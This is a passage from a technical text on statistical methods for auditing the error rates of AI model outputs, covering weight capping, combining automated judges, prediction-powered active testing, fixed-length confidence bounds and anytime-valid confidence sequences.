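where π̄ is the average audit probability. Under design C, this makes the error rate about 0.02 points too high, which is negligible next to a standard error of 0.97 points. They warn that the bias can be large when units with small selection probabilities have unusually high values.

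*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) considers replacing the denominator of the Hájek estimate with

(1 − λ)n + λ Σ (A_t / π_t),

which gives plain weighting at λ = 0 and the Hájek estimate at λ = 1. A λ above 1 can reduce the variance further, but a very large λ pulls the estimate towards zero. For the share of errors under design C, the best λ is only about 0.35, which amounts to predicting 1% for every output. At λ = 2 the standard error would rise to about 1.06 points. An auditor of rare errors therefore should not assume that a stronger adjustment gives a better estimate.

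### Capping the weights

A more drastic way to reduce the variance is to limit the weights. The auditor chooses a cap c and replaces any weight 1/π above c with c. Under design C, a cap of 20 leaves the flagged weights at 1.1 and cuts the unflagged weights from 100 to 20. The standard error falls from 0.96 to 0.24 points.

The capped estimate counts only a fifth of the unflagged errors on average, so they contribute 0.18 points instead of 0.9. Flagged errors still contribute 2.0 points, which brings the average estimate to 2.18%, or 0.72 points too low. Its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance, is 0.76 points, compared with 0.96 for the uncapped estimate, so by that measure the cap helps at this sample size. With more than about 17,000 outputs, the cap would increase the root-mean-square error, because its bias stays the same while the uncapped estimate's standard error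 keeps shrinking.

Capping is acceptable if the auditor can show that the bias is small compared with the precision needed. In this example the bias is −0.72r, where r is the error rate among unflagged outputs. If a separate, thorough review has established that r is at most 0.1%, the cap lowers the estimate by at most 0.07 points, which is worth accepting for a large reduction in variance. An audit under design C can't establish such a limit on r by itself. Even if it finds no unflagged errors, there could still be 298 of them, in which case r would be 3.3% and the cap would lower the estimate by 2.4 points.

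The cap is dangerous for a safety claim because it always biases this estimate downwards, and the bias grows with the number of errors in the least-audited group. If the error rate among unflagged outputs rose from 1% to 5%, the true overall rate would rise from 2.9% to 6.5%, but the capped estimate would average only 2.9%. A developer who had promised an error rate below 3% would, on average, report a rate within that limit when the true rate was more than twice the limit. The capped estimate's small standard error would also make it look more reliable than an estimate based on the full weights.

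Combining the cap with another adjustment can change the direction of the bias. If the auditor caps the weights at 20 and then divides by their sum, the estimate under design C centres on about 7.8%, because the flagged outputs get too much weight. With residual correction and the same cap, the estimated unflagged error rate averages 80% of the predicted rate plus 20% of the true one. This estimate is unbiased if the prediction is right on average for that group, but the audit provides only weak evidence about whether it is.

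An auditor who wants no weight above 20 can avoid the bias by setting a minimum audit probability of 0.05 before the audit begins. Design B does this with the same 1,000 audits, and its standard error is 0.46 points.

### Combining several judges

An auditor with several automated judges can use a weighted sum of their scores as the prediction f(X). The residual-corrected estimate is unbiased for any weights that the auditor fixes in advance or learns from earlier audits. The best weights λ_j minimise the part of the variance that depends on them,

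E[(1/π(X) − 1)(Y − Σ λ_j f_j(X))²],

where f_j is the score from judge j. This is a least-squares regression of audit results on judge scores that gives more importance to outputs with low audit probabilities.

Gao and colleagues include a constant in the combination, so once the weights have been learned, a judge that overstates every error probability by ten points is as useful as it would be without that bias. Two judges that make the same mistakes share the weight that one of them would have received. Adding a judge cannot raise the lowest variance attainable with perfect knowledge of m and σ, but it can raise the variance in a finite sample because the auditor has more to estimate. Design A finds about 29 errors in the running example, which is too few to learn reliable weights for many judges.

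Gao and colleagues tested whether learning the combination helps by comparing it with two simpler ways of using the same predictions, under uniform auditing and with the same audited labels. One used the predictions unchanged, and the other recalibrated them by regression on earlier audits. All three performed about equally well when the predictions were well calibrated, although the learned combination needed fewer labels for the narrowest intervals. When the researchers distorted each prediction p into 0.15 + 0.60p, the learned combination reached the target interval widths with fewer labels than either alternative.

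They also tested their full method with faulty judges. In one simulation every judge's scores were too high, in another the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in a third all the judges responded in the wrong direction to a relevant hidden feature on about 8% of items. The confidence sequences kept their stated coverage in all three, and the method still needed the fewest human labels.

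Judges can also differ in price. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose which predictors to query for each case, how to weight their predictions and the probability of requesting a human label, within one budget. They first fit the weights and a model of the residuals on a separate set of fully labelled cases. For each new case, they choose the set of predictors with the best trade-off between query cost and expected residual, then decide at random whether to obtain the human label.

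The researchers tested the method on simulated data, income records, bank marketing records and a clinical task, with a cheap and an expensive predictor for each. The clinical task was to estimate how often AI-written summaries of laboratory results matched the patient's record. The researchers had altered some of the records, so they knew the answers without human review. Across 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value 91% of the time and were on average about 20% narrower than those from uniformly chosen labels with no predictions.

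Even with one predictor, the weight on its predictions had a large effect on interval width. Under uniform labelling, adding the cheap predictor's full correction made the intervals 5.3% wider than using no predictions, while a tuned weight made them 4.6% narrower. Both comparisons count the cost of the predictions against the budget but not the cost of labelling the calibration set, so an organisation that runs only one audit would gain less than the reported 20%.

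*Don't Match the Noise* reports a similar limit on using audits to correct a measure of the distance between two distributions. Once the measurement noise was about as large as the natural spread of the data, the correction mostly added variance, and the audited values alone gave a better estimate.

### Prediction-powered active testing

Auditors can also add predictions to LURE, the estimator for a fixed pool audited without replacement. In prediction-powered active testing, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues estimate a model's average loss, which is the error rate θ if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A separate model, the proxy, predicts the correct label for every example, and comparing those labels with the evaluated model's answers gives a predicted loss f_i. With f̄ as the average predicted loss over the whole pool and v_m as the LURE weights, the estimate is

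(1/M) Σ v_m [Y_m − λ(f_m − f̄)],

where Y_m and f_m are the true and predicted loss of the m-th audited example. The predicted part averages to zero over the pool, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE. For given picking probabilities, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the control variate. A λ more than twice the best value makes the estimate less precise than LURE.

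Suppose an auditor in the running example makes 1,000 uniform picks and uses the flag as the prediction, with 1 for flagged outputs and 0 for the others. The standard error is 0.50 points without the prediction and 0.47 points at λ = 0.19, the best value. It rises to 0.55 points at λ = 0.5 and 0.87 points at λ = 1, because only one flagged output in five is an error. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest fixing λ at 1 or 0.5, but they assume that predicted and true losses vary on a similar scale.

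Their third option is to estimate λ during the audit by regressing the true losses on the centred predictions f_i − f̄, using LURE weights for the part that requires labels. They start λ at 0.5 and update it after every 100 labels. Estimating λ this way adds a small bias that disappears as the number of labels grows. They also pick each example with probability proportional to the expected size of its residual Y − λ(f − f̄) instead of its expected loss.

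The main experiments used four tabular regression datasets and two image-classification datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Each experiment had a budget of 500 labels and was repeated 1,000 times. The proxies were TabPFN-2.5, a general model for tabular data, and a version of the image model CLIP. The method had a lower median squared error than LURE and uniform sampling on every dataset with all three choices of λ, except that λ = 1 only matched uniform sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. An estimator that uses a model to fill in the missing losses sometimes did better at very small budgets, but it was biased.

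Predictions reduced the error even without targeted picking. In a separate comparison on representative datasets, uniform sampling with the control variate had a lower error than either uniform sampling or LURE without it, and the full method's error was lower still. On the image datasets, LURE did worse than uniform sampling, probably because its guiding model predicted the losses poorly. The new method was less sensitive to poor predictions because it subtracted the predicted losses, leaving residuals that varied less than the losses.

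The 90% confidence intervals were also narrower than those from LURE and uniform sampling on the representative datasets, and reached their stated coverage with the same number of labels or fewer. The main exception was CIFAR-100, where intervals with λ = 0.5 were about as wide as LURE's. The researchers also compared their method with that of Zrnic and Candès on two datasets. On a tabular dataset describing metabolic pathways, the researchers' intervals were substantially narrower, with an average width of 0.010 and coverage of 88% to 90%. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the older method's intervals were about as narrow or slightly narrower, but their coverage was further from the stated 90%.

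These experiments measured squared error and cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gave to the correct label. Both vary continuously, so a good proxy can predict much of the difference between examples. In an audit of rare errors, each outcome is either zero or one, and the gain will be smaller unless the proxy can identify which safe-looking outputs are wrong.

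## Confidence intervals for an audit of planned length

A 95% confidence interval is designed to contain θ in 95% of repetitions of the whole audit. The methods in this section assume that the auditor fixed the number of outputs, n, in advance and that the outputs are drawn from an unchanging source. They all start from the weighted terms Z_t = A_t Y_t / π_t, whose average is the estimate θ̂.

### The normal interval

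The usual choice is the normal or Wald interval,

θ̂ ± 1.96 · s/√n,

where s² is the sample variance of all n terms, including the zeros for unaudited outputs. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. If s equals the true standard deviation, the half-widths (the distances from the centre to either end) are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points for designs A, B and C.

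The ordinary central limit theorem, which justifies this interval for independent terms, does not cover an adaptive audit, where each π_t depends on earlier results. The martingale central limit theorem does. It requires the differences D_t = Z_t − θ to have mean zero given the history, which they do, and adds two conditions. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) writes them out for adaptively chosen labels:

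(1/n) Σ Var(D_t | H_{t−1}) → σ²

(1/n) Σ E[D_t² · 1(|D_t| > ε√n) | H_{t−1}] → 0 for every ε > 0.

The arrows mean that the probability that the left side is within any fixed distance of the right side approaches 1 as n grows. The expression 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If both conditions hold, the distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².

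The variance condition requires σ² to be the same positive number in every run of the audit. The Lindeberg condition prevents a few very large terms from dominating the sum. A fixed minimum audit probability π_min guarantees the Lindeberg condition because no term exceeds 1/π_min, and ε√n exceeds this bound once n is large enough.

### How an adaptive rule can violate the variance condition

Under the earlier rule, the audit starts with design B and switches to design C if the first 1,000 outputs yield no unflagged errors. As the stream continues, the average conditional variance approaches 0.921 in the runs that switch and 0.216 in the others. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution, which is not normal however long the audit runs.

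*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with two equally good treatments. In the first half of the trial, each is assigned with probability 0.5. In the second half, the one that looks better is assigned with probability 0.9. With outcomes of mean 0 and variance 1, a treatment's weighted terms have an average variance of about 1.6 if it looked better and 6 if it looked worse. In a million simulations of this trial, each with a million observations, the weighted estimate was unbiased but not normally distributed.

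The Wald interval divides by a standard error estimated from the same run, which removes part of the problem. In the simulation, Hadad and colleagues still found a relatively small departure from normality after this division, because the early results that determine the later probabilities are also part of the estimate. In the switching audit, the runs with the larger variance are those that found no unflagged errors at the start. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) explains that dividing by the run's own standard error works if the total variance reveals little about the results themselves. In the paper's two-treatment example with plain averages, this condition holds when the first stage is a vanishing share of the trial and fails when it is half.

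An adaptive rule that converges does not have this problem. Zrnic and Candès prove that the normal interval for their sequential method is valid in large samples if the predictive model and the sampling rule both converge. Gao and colleagues show that their learned audit rule meets the variance condition when its fitted models converge to the truth. Hadad and colleagues object that experimenters often use adaptive designs because the budget is small, so they rarely collect much data after the rule has converged.

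### Reweighting the terms

Hadad and colleagues repair the variance condition by giving each term a second weight h_t, chosen from the history:

θ̂_h = Σ h_t Z_t / Σ h_t.

Let s_t² be the variance of Z_t given the history. With h_t = 1/s_t, each h_t D_t has a conditional variance of 1, so these variances add up to n regardless of which items are audited and what the audits find. In an experiment that assigns one treatment with probability e_t, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/e_t, so the simplest choice is h_t = √e_t, which doesn't require estimating any variances.

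An audit is harder because flagged and unflagged outputs have different probabilities of being audited at the same moment. Bibaut and Kallus describe a version for this case that estimates s_t from past results. In the switching audit, with the true values of s_t, outputs seen after the switch get 0.48 times the weight of earlier ones, and the standard error falls slightly, from 0.92 to 0.87 points.

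With estimated values, the method can go wrong in exactly these runs. An auditor who has found no unflagged errors would estimate s_t as 0.19 under design B and 0.15 under design C, and so would give more weight to the outputs from design C. Bibaut and Kallus also describe weights that don't require a model of the outcomes, but these rely on the probabilities settling close to their average over many runs.

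In simulations by Hadad and colleagues, the reweighted intervals contained the true value about as often as stated, even when the worst of three treatments received only about 50 of 100,000 observations. However, the simulated outcomes were continuous, whereas 50 audits of safe-looking outputs might find no errors.

Reweighting also has costs:

- The random denominator adds a small bias.
- The auditor must know the probabilities, and they may not fall too quickly.
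- The interval is valid only at the planned length.
- Different periods count unequally, so if the error rate drifts, the result is no longer the rate for the period as a whole.

### A narrow interval that misses the true rate

Design C has fixed probabilities, so it meets the variance condition exactly, and reweighting would not change its estimate. Its normal interval fails because 10,000 outputs are too few to make each output's influence negligible, which the Lindeberg condition ensures only in the limit. One audited unflagged error moves the estimate by 1.0 percentage point, more than the standard error of 0.96 points.

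In the 40% of runs where the audit finds no unflagged error, the interval is 1.7% to 2.3%, which excludes the true rate of 2.9%. The interval is about 1.0% to 5.0% when the audit finds one unflagged error and 1.2% to 6.8% when it finds two. Both contain the true rate, as do nearly all intervals from runs with three or more unflagged errors. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate in about 60% of runs, and almost all the intervals that miss it are too low.

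The intervals that miss the true rate are also the narrowest, at 0.6 points wide, while those that contain it are at least about 4 points wide. An organisation that accepted only audits with an interval narrower than one point would therefore accept only the runs whose intervals miss the true rate.

The auditor cannot detect this problem from the sample variance, because it depends on the same few errors. Under design C, the sample variance has a standard error of about 0.95, while the true variance is 0.92. *Pro-Active Inference* adds a condition on the fourth power of the weighted residuals to make the variance estimate reliable in large samples. Design C meets such a condition in principle because its weights are bounded, but the fourth powers can still be very large, since a weight of 100 contributes a factor of 100 million.

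Designs A and B have smaller weights. If the auditor repeated the audit on the same 10,000 outputs, the normal interval would contain the true rate about 95% of the time under design A and 93% under design B.

A longer stream does not make the normal approximation more accurate if the auditor lowers the floor in proportion. Bibaut and Kallus note that a probability that falls in proportion to 1/n can violate the condition on large terms. The floor of 3/k, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of k errors, falls at this rate when k grows in proportion to the stream's length. The audit then finds about three errors in the neglected group however long it runs, and a count that averages three is not close to normally distributed.

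### Bounds that hold at any sample size

Finite-sample bounds guarantee at least the stated coverage at the actual n without relying on a normal approximation, but their intervals are wider. In the formulas below, R = 1/π_min is the range of one term, δ is the allowed probability of a miss (here 0.05), and L = ln(2/δ) = 3.69. The 2 is there because the interval allows a miss probability of δ/2 on each side.

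Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. Its half-width is

R · √(L / (2n)).

The bound also holds for adaptive audits, because each term stays between 0 and R regardless of earlier audit results. For designs A, B and C, it gives 13.6, 27.2 and 136 percentage points. It is this wide because it allows for the largest possible variance of terms in that range, R²/4. For design B, this maximum is 100, while the actual variance is 0.216. A variance of 100 would require half the terms to be 0 and half to be 20, which would imply an impossible error rate of 1,000%.

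Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance V of one term. In the form that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive from the closely related Bennett inequality, the half-width is

√(2VL/n) + RL/(3n).

The first part resembles the Wald half-width, with √(2L) = 2.72 in place of 1.96. The second part allows for rare, very large terms and shrinks faster than the first as n grows. Design B's half-width is 1.26 + 0.25 = 1.5 points, and design C's is 2.61 + 1.23 = 3.8 points.

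Freedman's inequality extends this bound to martingales, and so to adaptive audits. The auditor replaces V with a number that the average conditional variance cannot exceed in any run. For the switching rule, that number can be 0.921, because neither of its two designs has a larger variance. The half-width is then 3.8 points, whether or not the audit switches designs.

Both inequalities require a variance that the auditor does not know, since it depends on the error rate among unflagged outputs. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance s² instead. Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation of n independent terms exceeds s by at most

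R · √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)).

Substituting this into Bernstein's inequality multiplies two square roots, which adds another part proportional to R/n. The coefficient 1/3 then becomes 2 + 1/3 = 7/3. The auditor has to allow for two possible failures on each side, one in the estimated variance and one in the estimate itself, so the logarithm becomes L′ = ln(4/δ) = 4.38. The half-width is

√(2s²L′/n) + 7RL′ / (3(n − 1)).

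When design C finds no unflagged errors, s is only 0.15, but the allowance for a mistake in s is 2.96. The interval is therefore 2.0% ± 10.7 points instead of ± 0.3. It is much too wide to be useful, but it contains the true rate. Maurer and Pontil's proof requires independent terms, so it covers designs A, B and C but not an audit whose probabilities change with the results.

The table compares the four methods for 10,000 outputs and 1,000 expected audits. The empirical Bernstein row assumes that the sample variance equals the true variance.

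| Method | What the auditor must know | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Nothing, but the normal approximation must hold | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Bernstein or Freedman | Range and a limit on the variance | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Range | 2.6 | 3.4 | 13.1 |
| Hoeffding | Range | 13.6 | 27.2 | over 100 |

Design B has the smaller variance, yet the empirical Bernstein bound is narrower for design A because design B has twice the range. Design B would give the narrower bound only with more than about 220,000 outputs. An auditor who plans to use this bound should therefore target risky outputs less strongly than one who only wants to minimize the variance.

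An auditor who samples uniformly can avoid most of the extra width from Hoeffding's inequality by drawing exactly 1,000 outputs and averaging their audit results. Each result is 0 or 1, so the range is 1 and the interval's half-width is 4.3 percentage points instead of 13.6.

A confidence bound that ignores the variance can require many more expert reviews. In the Kenyan wildlife records of Lin and colleagues, Serfling's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for sampling without replacement, requires 4,154 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. A Wald interval requires 1,481, although that figure relies on the normal approximation and on the true variance, which an auditor would not know.

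### An upper limit for any adaptive rule

A safety claim often needs only an upper limit on the error rate. The auditor can then drop the allowance for very large terms, because a large term can only make the estimate too high. For any λ > 0 and any z ≥ 0,

e^(−λz) ≤ 1 − λz + λ²z²/2.

Given the history, Z_t has mean θ, and the mean of Z_t² is at most θ/π_min. Therefore

E[e^(−λZ_t) | H_{t−1}] ≤ exp(−λθ + λ²θ/(2π_min)).

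Multiplying these bounds over n outputs and applying Markov's inequality with the best λ shows that the estimate falls short of θ by x or more with probability at most exp(−n x² π_min / (2θ)). Setting this probability to δ and solving for θ gives the upper limit

(√a + √(a + θ̂))², where a = ln(1/δ) / (2nπ_min).

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any adaptive rule that respects the floor, however poor its risk score. It applies to the plain weighted estimate but not to the residual-corrected one, whose terms can be negative. The 95% upper limit is 5.5% for design B with an estimate of 2.9%, and 9.6% for a run of design C with an estimate of 2.0%.

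If the outputs fall into a few groups, the auditor can often get a lower limit by simulating the audit. Bibaut and Kallus describe this approach for outcomes that are 0 or 1:

1. List many combinations of possible error rates for the groups.
2. For each combination, simulate the entire audit many times with the same adaptive rule.
3. Keep the combinations under which the actual result would not be unusually extreme.
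4. Report the smallest and largest overall error rates among those kept.

The simulation reproduces the effect of the adaptive rule, so the auditor doesn't need a normal approximation. The method assumes that each group has a constant error rate, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. Design C has fixed probabilities, so the earlier direct calculation is enough. With the flagged errors taken as known, that calculation gave an upper limit of 5.0% for a run that finds no unflagged errors, about half the limit from the general formula.

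### How many outputs each method needs

Solving Hoeffding's formula for n shows how many outputs the auditor needs for a half-width of w:

n = L / (2w²π_min²).

Lowering the minimum audit probability by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the required number of outputs by 100. For Bernstein's inequality, it is enough to make each of its two parts at most w/2. Since V is at most θ/π_min, this requires no more than

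n = (L/π_min) · max(8θ/w², 2/(3w)).

Here the same reduction in π_min multiplies the requirement by at most ten. The increase is smaller if few errors are among the least-audited outputs. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove a similar result for auditing a fixed pool without replacement, with a variance bound that is also inversely proportional to the sampling floor.

The next table gives the number of outputs needed for a half-width of one percentage point when the auditor checks a tenth of them.

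| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 11,100 | 8,300 | 35,400 |
| Bernstein or Freedman | 23,700 | 20,500 | 90,900 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 43,400 | 51,700 | 242,000 |
| Hoeffding | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 184 million |

The Wald figure for design C is too optimistic. With 35,400 outputs, the audit would find only about three unflagged errors on average, so the normal approximation would still be poor.

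### Choosing a method

Before the audit, the auditor can check whether a normal interval is reasonable by dividing the largest possible effect of one audited error, 1/(nπ_min), by the planned standard error. This ratio is 0.19 for design A, 0.43 for design B and 1.04 for design C, and the actual coverage is about 95%, 93% and 60%, respectively. As a rule of thumb from these examples, a normal interval is reasonable if the ratio is below about 0.2 and the audit rule is fixed or settles early. The planned standard error should come from the error rates assumed before the audit, because the observed standard error is too small in the runs where the interval fails.

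If the ratio is small but the rule may keep changing, the auditor can use the reweighted estimate of Hadad and colleagues, as long as the error rate is stable over time. If the ratio is larger, or the result needs a guarantee, the auditor should use a finite-sample bound. Freedman's inequality suits an adaptive audit with a defensible limit on the variance, and the empirical Bernstein bound suits a large audit with fixed probabilities. If the auditor needs only an upper limit, the formula based on π_min is usually enough, or a simulation if there are only a few groups. Hoeffding's inequality is practical mainly for uniform audits, where the auditor can average the results directly.

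The auditor should choose the method before seeing any results, because picking the narrowest of several intervals afterwards lowers the coverage. The auditor should also keep to the planned n. Checking the interval as results arrive requires a confidence sequence instead. If every suitable method gives too wide an interval at the planned n, the auditor can raise π_min. For example, moving from design C to design B reduces the Bernstein half-width from 3.8 to 1.5 points with the same expected number of audits.

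## Confidence bounds that stay valid when the audit can stop at any time

Confidence intervals designed for an audit of planned length are not valid if the auditor can stop early or continue for longer. Suppose a developer may release a model once the 95% interval for its error rate lies entirely below 3%, and an auditor recomputes the interval every week. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but the developer can release the model after a single favourable week. If the estimates are normally distributed and the looks are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one interval misses is 8% for two looks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. This chance approaches 100% as the number of looks increases.

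Extending an inconclusive audit causes the same problem. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, give the example of an experimenter whose interval for a promising new policy still includes the old policy's value. The experimenter collects more data and computes a new interval, which no longer has its stated coverage because the new sample size depends on the first result.

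An auditor who plans ten looks in advance can give each one a miss probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, which makes a normal interval 43% wider. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, call this kind of correction crude. It doesn't account for successive intervals sharing most of their data, and it gives no guarantee for an unplanned eleventh look.

### What a confidence sequence promises

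A confidence sequence is a series of intervals [L_n, U_n], one for each number of outputs n, with

P(L_n ≤ θ ≤ U_n for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the allowed probability of a miss. An ordinary interval satisfies P(L_n ≤ θ ≤ U_n) ≥ 1 − δ separately for each n, so different runs of the audit can miss at different times, and the misses add up. With a 95% confidence sequence, at least 95% of runs never have a miss at all.

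The auditor can therefore stop for any reason, including the results so far. Intervals are valid under every stopping rule if and only if they form a confidence sequence, a result that Waudby-Smith and colleagues credit to Howard and colleagues (2021). Gao and colleagues add that the guarantee holds even if the auditor changes the stopping rule after looking at the data.

The auditor can report the overlap of all the intervals so far, which never gets wider as the audit continues. If every interval contains θ, their overlap does too. This method requires θ to stay the same throughout the audit.

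A confidence sequence keeps the interval valid whenever the audit stops, but the point estimate can still be biased. If the auditor stops because they have just found an error, the weighted estimate is biased upwards, as in the earlier example with two outputs.

### Ville's inequality

Most confidence sequences rest on Ville's inequality, which can be explained with a gambling example. If a gambler starts with a wealth of 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting wealth, no matter how long the game lasts.

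To see why, suppose that the gambler leaves as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, and after T rounds otherwise. No leaving rule can change the average result of a fair game with a fixed last round, so the average final wealth is 1. The wealth is at least 1/δ in the runs that reached the target and at least zero in the others. Therefore

1 ≥ P(target reached within T rounds) · 1/δ,

and the probability is at most δ. This holds for every T, so it also holds without a time limit. The argument still works if the bets are unfavourable, because the average final wealth is then at most 1.

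Markov's inequality gives the same limit for the wealth at one fixed time. Ville's inequality extends that limit to all times without increasing δ. To build a confidence sequence, the auditor needs a quantity that behaves like the wealth in a fair game if θ has a particular value and tends to grow otherwise.

### A bound from the range alone

Ao and colleagues use only the range of the weighted terms. Their estimate is the residual-corrected one, with the judge's score, between 0 and 1, as the prediction f(X_t). Its residual terms are

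r_t = A_t (Y_t − f(X_t)) / π_t.

Each residual term lies between −1/π_min and 1/π_min. Let S_n be the sum of the first n residual terms after subtracting their common mean. Hoeffding's lemma limits how quickly the exponential of a bounded quantity can grow on average. Here it implies that

exp(λS_n − λ²V_n/2), with V_n = n/π_min²,

behaves like the wealth in a fair or unfavourable game for every fixed λ. The number 1/π_min² is the variance proxy of one output, an upper limit that stands in for its unknown variance.

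Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, S_n stays below ln(1/δ)/λ + λV_n/2 at all times. This bound grows linearly in V_n, but the typical size of S_n grows like √V_n. The bound is therefore close to the best possible near one value of V_n and much too high elsewhere, and changing λ only changes which value that is.

The remedy is to stitch together many lines. Ao and colleagues divide V_n into blocks that double in length, with block j running from 2^(j−1) to 2^j. Each block has its own λ and a share w_j = 0.608/(j + 1)² of the error allowance, and the shares add up to 1. The half-width in block j is

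√(2 · 2^j · ln(2/(δw_j))) / n.

For 10,000 outputs and π_min = 0.05, V_n is 10,000 × 400 = 4 million. This lies in block 22, which ends at 4,194,304 and has a share of 0.00115. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.46 and the square root is about 9,370, so the half-width is 0.94. An auditor can learn nothing about an error rate from an interval of plus or minus 94 percentage points. This interval also covers only the residual part. The average judge score has its own confidence sequence, which adds 2.8 points and uses another 5% of error allowance.

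The bound is wide mainly because its variance proxy is 400 per output, while the actual variance under design B is about 0.2 if the predictions are the true group rates. Validity at all times accounts for only a small part of the width. For the same residual terms, Hoeffding's bound for an audit of fixed length would already give 54 points, and continuous monitoring multiplies this by 1.7. With floors of 0.10 and 0.01, as in designs A and C, the half-widths are 46 and 540 points.

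The half-width also jumps at the start of each new block. Within a block, the square root is constant, so the half-width falls in proportion to 1/n. In this example, it rises from 0.89 to 1.27 between outputs 10,485 and 10,486. The auditor can avoid the jump by reporting the overlap between the current interval and earlier ones.

Ao and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, but the auditor can compute its width before the audit begins, because the width depends only on n, π_min and δ. The bound is valid for every audit rule that never audits with probability below π_min. The width also shrinks to zero, which Ao and colleagues need to prove that their selection procedure ends. The procedure stops when one configuration's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, and it picks the wrong configuration with probability at most δ. In an experiment with four configurations,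 the bounds contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but no run had stopped after 2,000 rounds.

The bound becomes informative in large audits with a high floor. With one million outputs and π_min = 0.5, V_n is again 4 million and the half-width is 0.94 percentage points. With π_min = 0.05, the auditor would need about 125 million outputs for a half-width of one percentage point. Auditing more than the floor requires does not narrow the bound, because the formula uses only π_min and not the actual audit probabilities.

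### Betting against a candidate error rate

A betting bound can adapt to the actual variance. For each candidate error rate m, imagine a gambler who bets that m is wrong. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and output t multiplies it by

1 + λ_t (Z_t − m),

where Z_t = A_t Y_t / π_t is the weighted term. The gambler chooses the stake λ_t before seeing output t. If m is the true rate, Z_t − m has mean zero given the history, so the game is fair and the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The auditor rejects every m whose gambler has reached that threshold. The remaining values form a confidence sequence.

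The audit probability may depend on both the history and the output's observables, but the stake may depend only on the history. If the gambler could raise the stake after seeing that an output is flagged, the bet would be profitable even when the error rate being tested is the true one, because 20% of flagged outputs are errors.

Any stakes that keep the wealth from going negative give a valid confidence sequence, but good stakes make it narrower. Let V be the variance of one term. For an m close to θ, the best stake is roughly (θ − m)/V, and the logarithm of the wealth then grows by about (θ − m)²/(2V) per output. With a threshold of 2/δ, the auditor can expect to reject candidates further from θ than

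√(2V ln(2/δ)/n).

For design B and 10,000 outputs, this is 1.26 percentage points, the same as the first part of Bernstein's bound for an audit whose length is fixed in advance. A real audit needs more than 10,000 outputs to reach that figure, because the gambler does not know θ or V and has to learn good stakes during the audit.

Karampatziakis and colleagues choose each stake by asking which one would have earned the most on past data. To make the calculation fast, they replace the logarithm of the wealth with a simpler lower bound,

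ln(1 + x) ≥ x − 0.773x² for x ≥ −1/2,

and never risk more than half the wealth on a single outcome. The lower bound on the logarithm of the wealth is then quadratic in m, so the auditor can find the end of the interval by solving a quadratic equation instead of testing a grid of candidates.

The method also splits the starting money in two, with one half bet on the true rate being higher than m and the other on it being lower. The bets on each side target the most extreme value not yet rejected on that side, because betting against the current estimate would earn little.

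### Why an upper bound is harder than a lower bound

To get a lower bound on the error rate, the gambler must reject values of m that are too small. The stake is then positive, and the worst outcome is Z_t = 0, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − λm. The gambler avoids debt if λ is at most 1/m. This limit does not depend on the weights, and a very large weight can only increase the gambler's wealth, so the lower bound needs no cap on the weights.

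An upper bound requires the opposite bet, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ(Z_t − m). The gambler now loses when the audit finds an error, and loses most when that error has the largest possible weight, 1/π_min. The stake must therefore satisfy

λ ≤ 1/(1/π_min − m),

which is approximately π_min. This limit applies to every output, even if no error with the largest weight ever occurs.

The next table shows how much this matters in the running example, where θ is 2.9%. It compares rejecting a rate of 2.0% with rejecting one of 3.8%, each 0.9 percentage points from θ. Each figure is the number of outputs it takes for the average logarithm of the wealth to reach ln 20 if the gambler uses the best constant stake.

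| Design | Outputs needed to reject 2.0% | Outputs needed to reject 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17,000 | 26,000 |
| B | 9,000 | 24,000 |
| C | 22,000 | 110,000 |

Compared with uniform auditing, design B nearly halves the number of outputs needed for the lower bound but barely reduces the number needed for the upper bound. Under design C, the upper bound needs five times as many outputs as the lower bound. A developer needs the upper bound to show that a model is safe, while a critic needs the lower bound to show that its error rate exceeds some limit. The same audit can therefore settle the critic's claim much earlier than the developer's.

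### When the audit finds no errors

The upper bound has a simple form if no audit ever finds an error. Every Z_t is then zero, and a gambler who always makes the largest permitted bet multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − mπ_min) at each output. After n outputs, the wealth reaches 1/δ for every m above

(1 − δ^(1/n)) / π_min ≈ ln(1/δ) / (nπ_min).

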